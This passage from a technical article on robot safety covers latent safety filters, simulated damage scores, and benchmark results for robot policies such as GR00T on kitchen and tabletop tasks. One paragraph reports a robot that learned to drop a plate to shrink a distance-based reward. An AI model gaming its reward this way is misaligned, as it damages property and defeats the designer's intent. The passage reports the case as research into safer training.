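The latent filter and the stricter constrained filter differed by only one toppling run out of 50. The latent filter's main advantage was that it let the arm finish its task, but it still allowed a failure in one in five runs.

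The researchers then used a real Franka arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles. Lifting the bag quickly by its closed end tips the sweets out, while lifting it by the open end is safe. They trained an unsafe policy on demonstrations of lifting the closed end, with the bag sealed inside so that nothing could fall out. In 15 runs with an open bag, this policy spilled sweets 11 times. With the filter, it spilled them 4 times, and 3 of those spills were a single Skittle. A second policy, trained on safe lifts, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't make this policy worse.

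The filter also corrected a person controlling the arm. It stopped a sharp upward pull on the closed end and slowed side-to-side movements, but it didn't interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

A later paper, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025), changes the training so that the filter can make smooth corrections instead of switching to the safety policy. It reports twice the task-completion rate of the switching filters.

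### Limits set by the training data

The filter can prevent only the failures that its world model can predict. To train that model for the Skittles task, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 careful demonstrations and 150 that spilled sweets. Spilling sweets does little damage, but few designers would pour water over 150 laptops to collect similar data.

The filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had learned only how Skittles bags move.

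Missing data can make the filter too cautious or not cautious enough. When the training data for the simulated car contained no right turns, the filter rejected positions from which a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that a world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome in a situation unlike its training data, and the filter then allows a dangerous action. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes making the filter more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been wrong.

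More data can't fix every error. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the encoder may map a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent state. The filter then has to allow both or block both, as with the opaque bottle.

Nakamura and colleagues also say that their filter has no formal safety guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong. Adding a constraint means learning V again, whereas a designer who wants to protect a second laptop with a keep-out zone only has to enter another box.

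### Damage as lost health

A simulator can also measure harm directly. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, give each object and the robot a health score that starts at 100 and falls as damage accumulates. The program checks three sources of damage at every time step. In these formulas, Λ sets how fast damage builds up, and it differs between sources and objects:

| Source | Health lost per step | Settings for a laptop |
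|---|---|---|
| Force | Λ·max(0, αF₁ + βF₂ − E) | α = 1, β = 0.5, E = 80, Λ = 100 |
| Heat or cold | Λ times the number of degrees outside the safe range | Safe from −20 to 50 °C, Λ = 0.1 |
| Liquid | Λ·max(0, n − n₀) | n₀ = 20 particles, Λ = 5 |

F₁ is the contact force in line with the object's acceleration, which is large in an impact. F₂ is the remaining contact force, such as steady pressure. E is the load the object can take without damage, and n is the number of liquid particles touching it. If 30 particles of water touch the laptop, it loses 50 points per step and is destroyed after two steps. The loss is the same whether the cup was above the keyboard or the water ran across the table.

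Tracking health is one way to enlarge the state space, and lost health can also serve as a training cost. A designer can cap the total health lost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Unlike a distance cost, this cost is zero until damage begins, so it gives no early warning. The designer also has to set each object's limits by hand, and the formulas only approximate real damage. Only one of the two simulators that Balaji and colleagues used can model heat and liquid.

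The researchers tested GR00T, a vision-language-action policy from the chip company NVIDIA, without training it further for these tasks. They counted a run as safe if the robot finished its task and the program detected no damage:

| Task | Completed (%) | Completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92 | 4 |
| Open a single door | 92 | 32 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92 | 12 |
| Turn on a stove | 88 | 8 |
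| Light wood | 60 | 0 |
| Move food from a counter to a microwave | 20 | 20 |

The robot has to touch the door or the controls in the first four tasks, so a distance cost would have to exempt those parts. The table doesn't show how much of the damage was to them.

Damage scores can improve training. In one task, a robot had to place a plate on a counter and earned more reward as the plate got closer to its target. It learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to reduce the distance. Subtracting the damage score from the reward raised the rate of safe completion from almost zero to more than 80%.

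For imitation learning, Balaji and colleagues recorded some demonstrations while the person controlling the robot could see the health scores, and others without the scores. They then removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. They tested the resulting policies on a real Franka arm that had to put a cereal box on a shelf of fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. Each policy had 10 trials per task:

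| Training demonstrations | Completed (%) | Completed safely (%) | Unsafe behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without health scores | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| All demonstrations, after removing damaging ones | 75 | 65 | 15 |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 of 20 trials to 3. Filtering may not explain the whole improvement, because the second policy also learned from people who had seen the health scores. The researchers judged safety on the real arm by looking for spills, toppled objects and other visible problems, since they couldn't measure health directly.

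### How much harm would a distance cost miss?

Balaji and colleagues' results show that robots often complete tasks while causing damage. They did not score the same runs with a distance cost, so the results don't measure how much of that damage a distance cost would miss.

*SafeVLA-Bench* comes closest to answering this question because it applies several safety rules to the same runs. This table gives the share of runs that broke each rule, counting only runs to which the rule applied:

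| Rule | Tabletop tasks (%) | Kitchen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force stays below 200 N | 12.2 | 40.3 |
| Other objects move less than 5 mm | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Held object tilts less than 15 degrees while being carried | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| Arm doesn't touch itself | 1.9 | 3.6 |

Depending on the policy, between 38% and 56% of successful kitchen runs broke at least one rule. A clearance cost would probably detect many of the cases in which the robot moved another object, because the arm usually has to come close first. It would detect a tilted cup only if the arm was also too close to something. But none of the rules measures clearance, so we can't tell from these figures how many violations a clearance cost would detect.

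Collision rates don't show which harms fall outside a region-based description either. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) criticizes them for counting any unwanted contact with an object other than the target, whether or not it is dangerous. The paper's own safety score also includes, for example, whether the robot leaves mugs and bottles upright, but the paper doesn't compare this with clearance.

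The missing experiment would be simple to run in a simulator that already tracks damage. Researchers would record h and every object's health in the same runs, then count the damaging runs in which h never fell below zero. If h never fell below zero in 25 of 40 damaging runs, the distance cost would have missed 62.5% of them. They would also need to count the harmless runs in which h fell below zero, since a wider margin would catch more damage but raise more false alarms. They would have to report damage to exempt objects separately, because no margin can detect a grip that is too strong.
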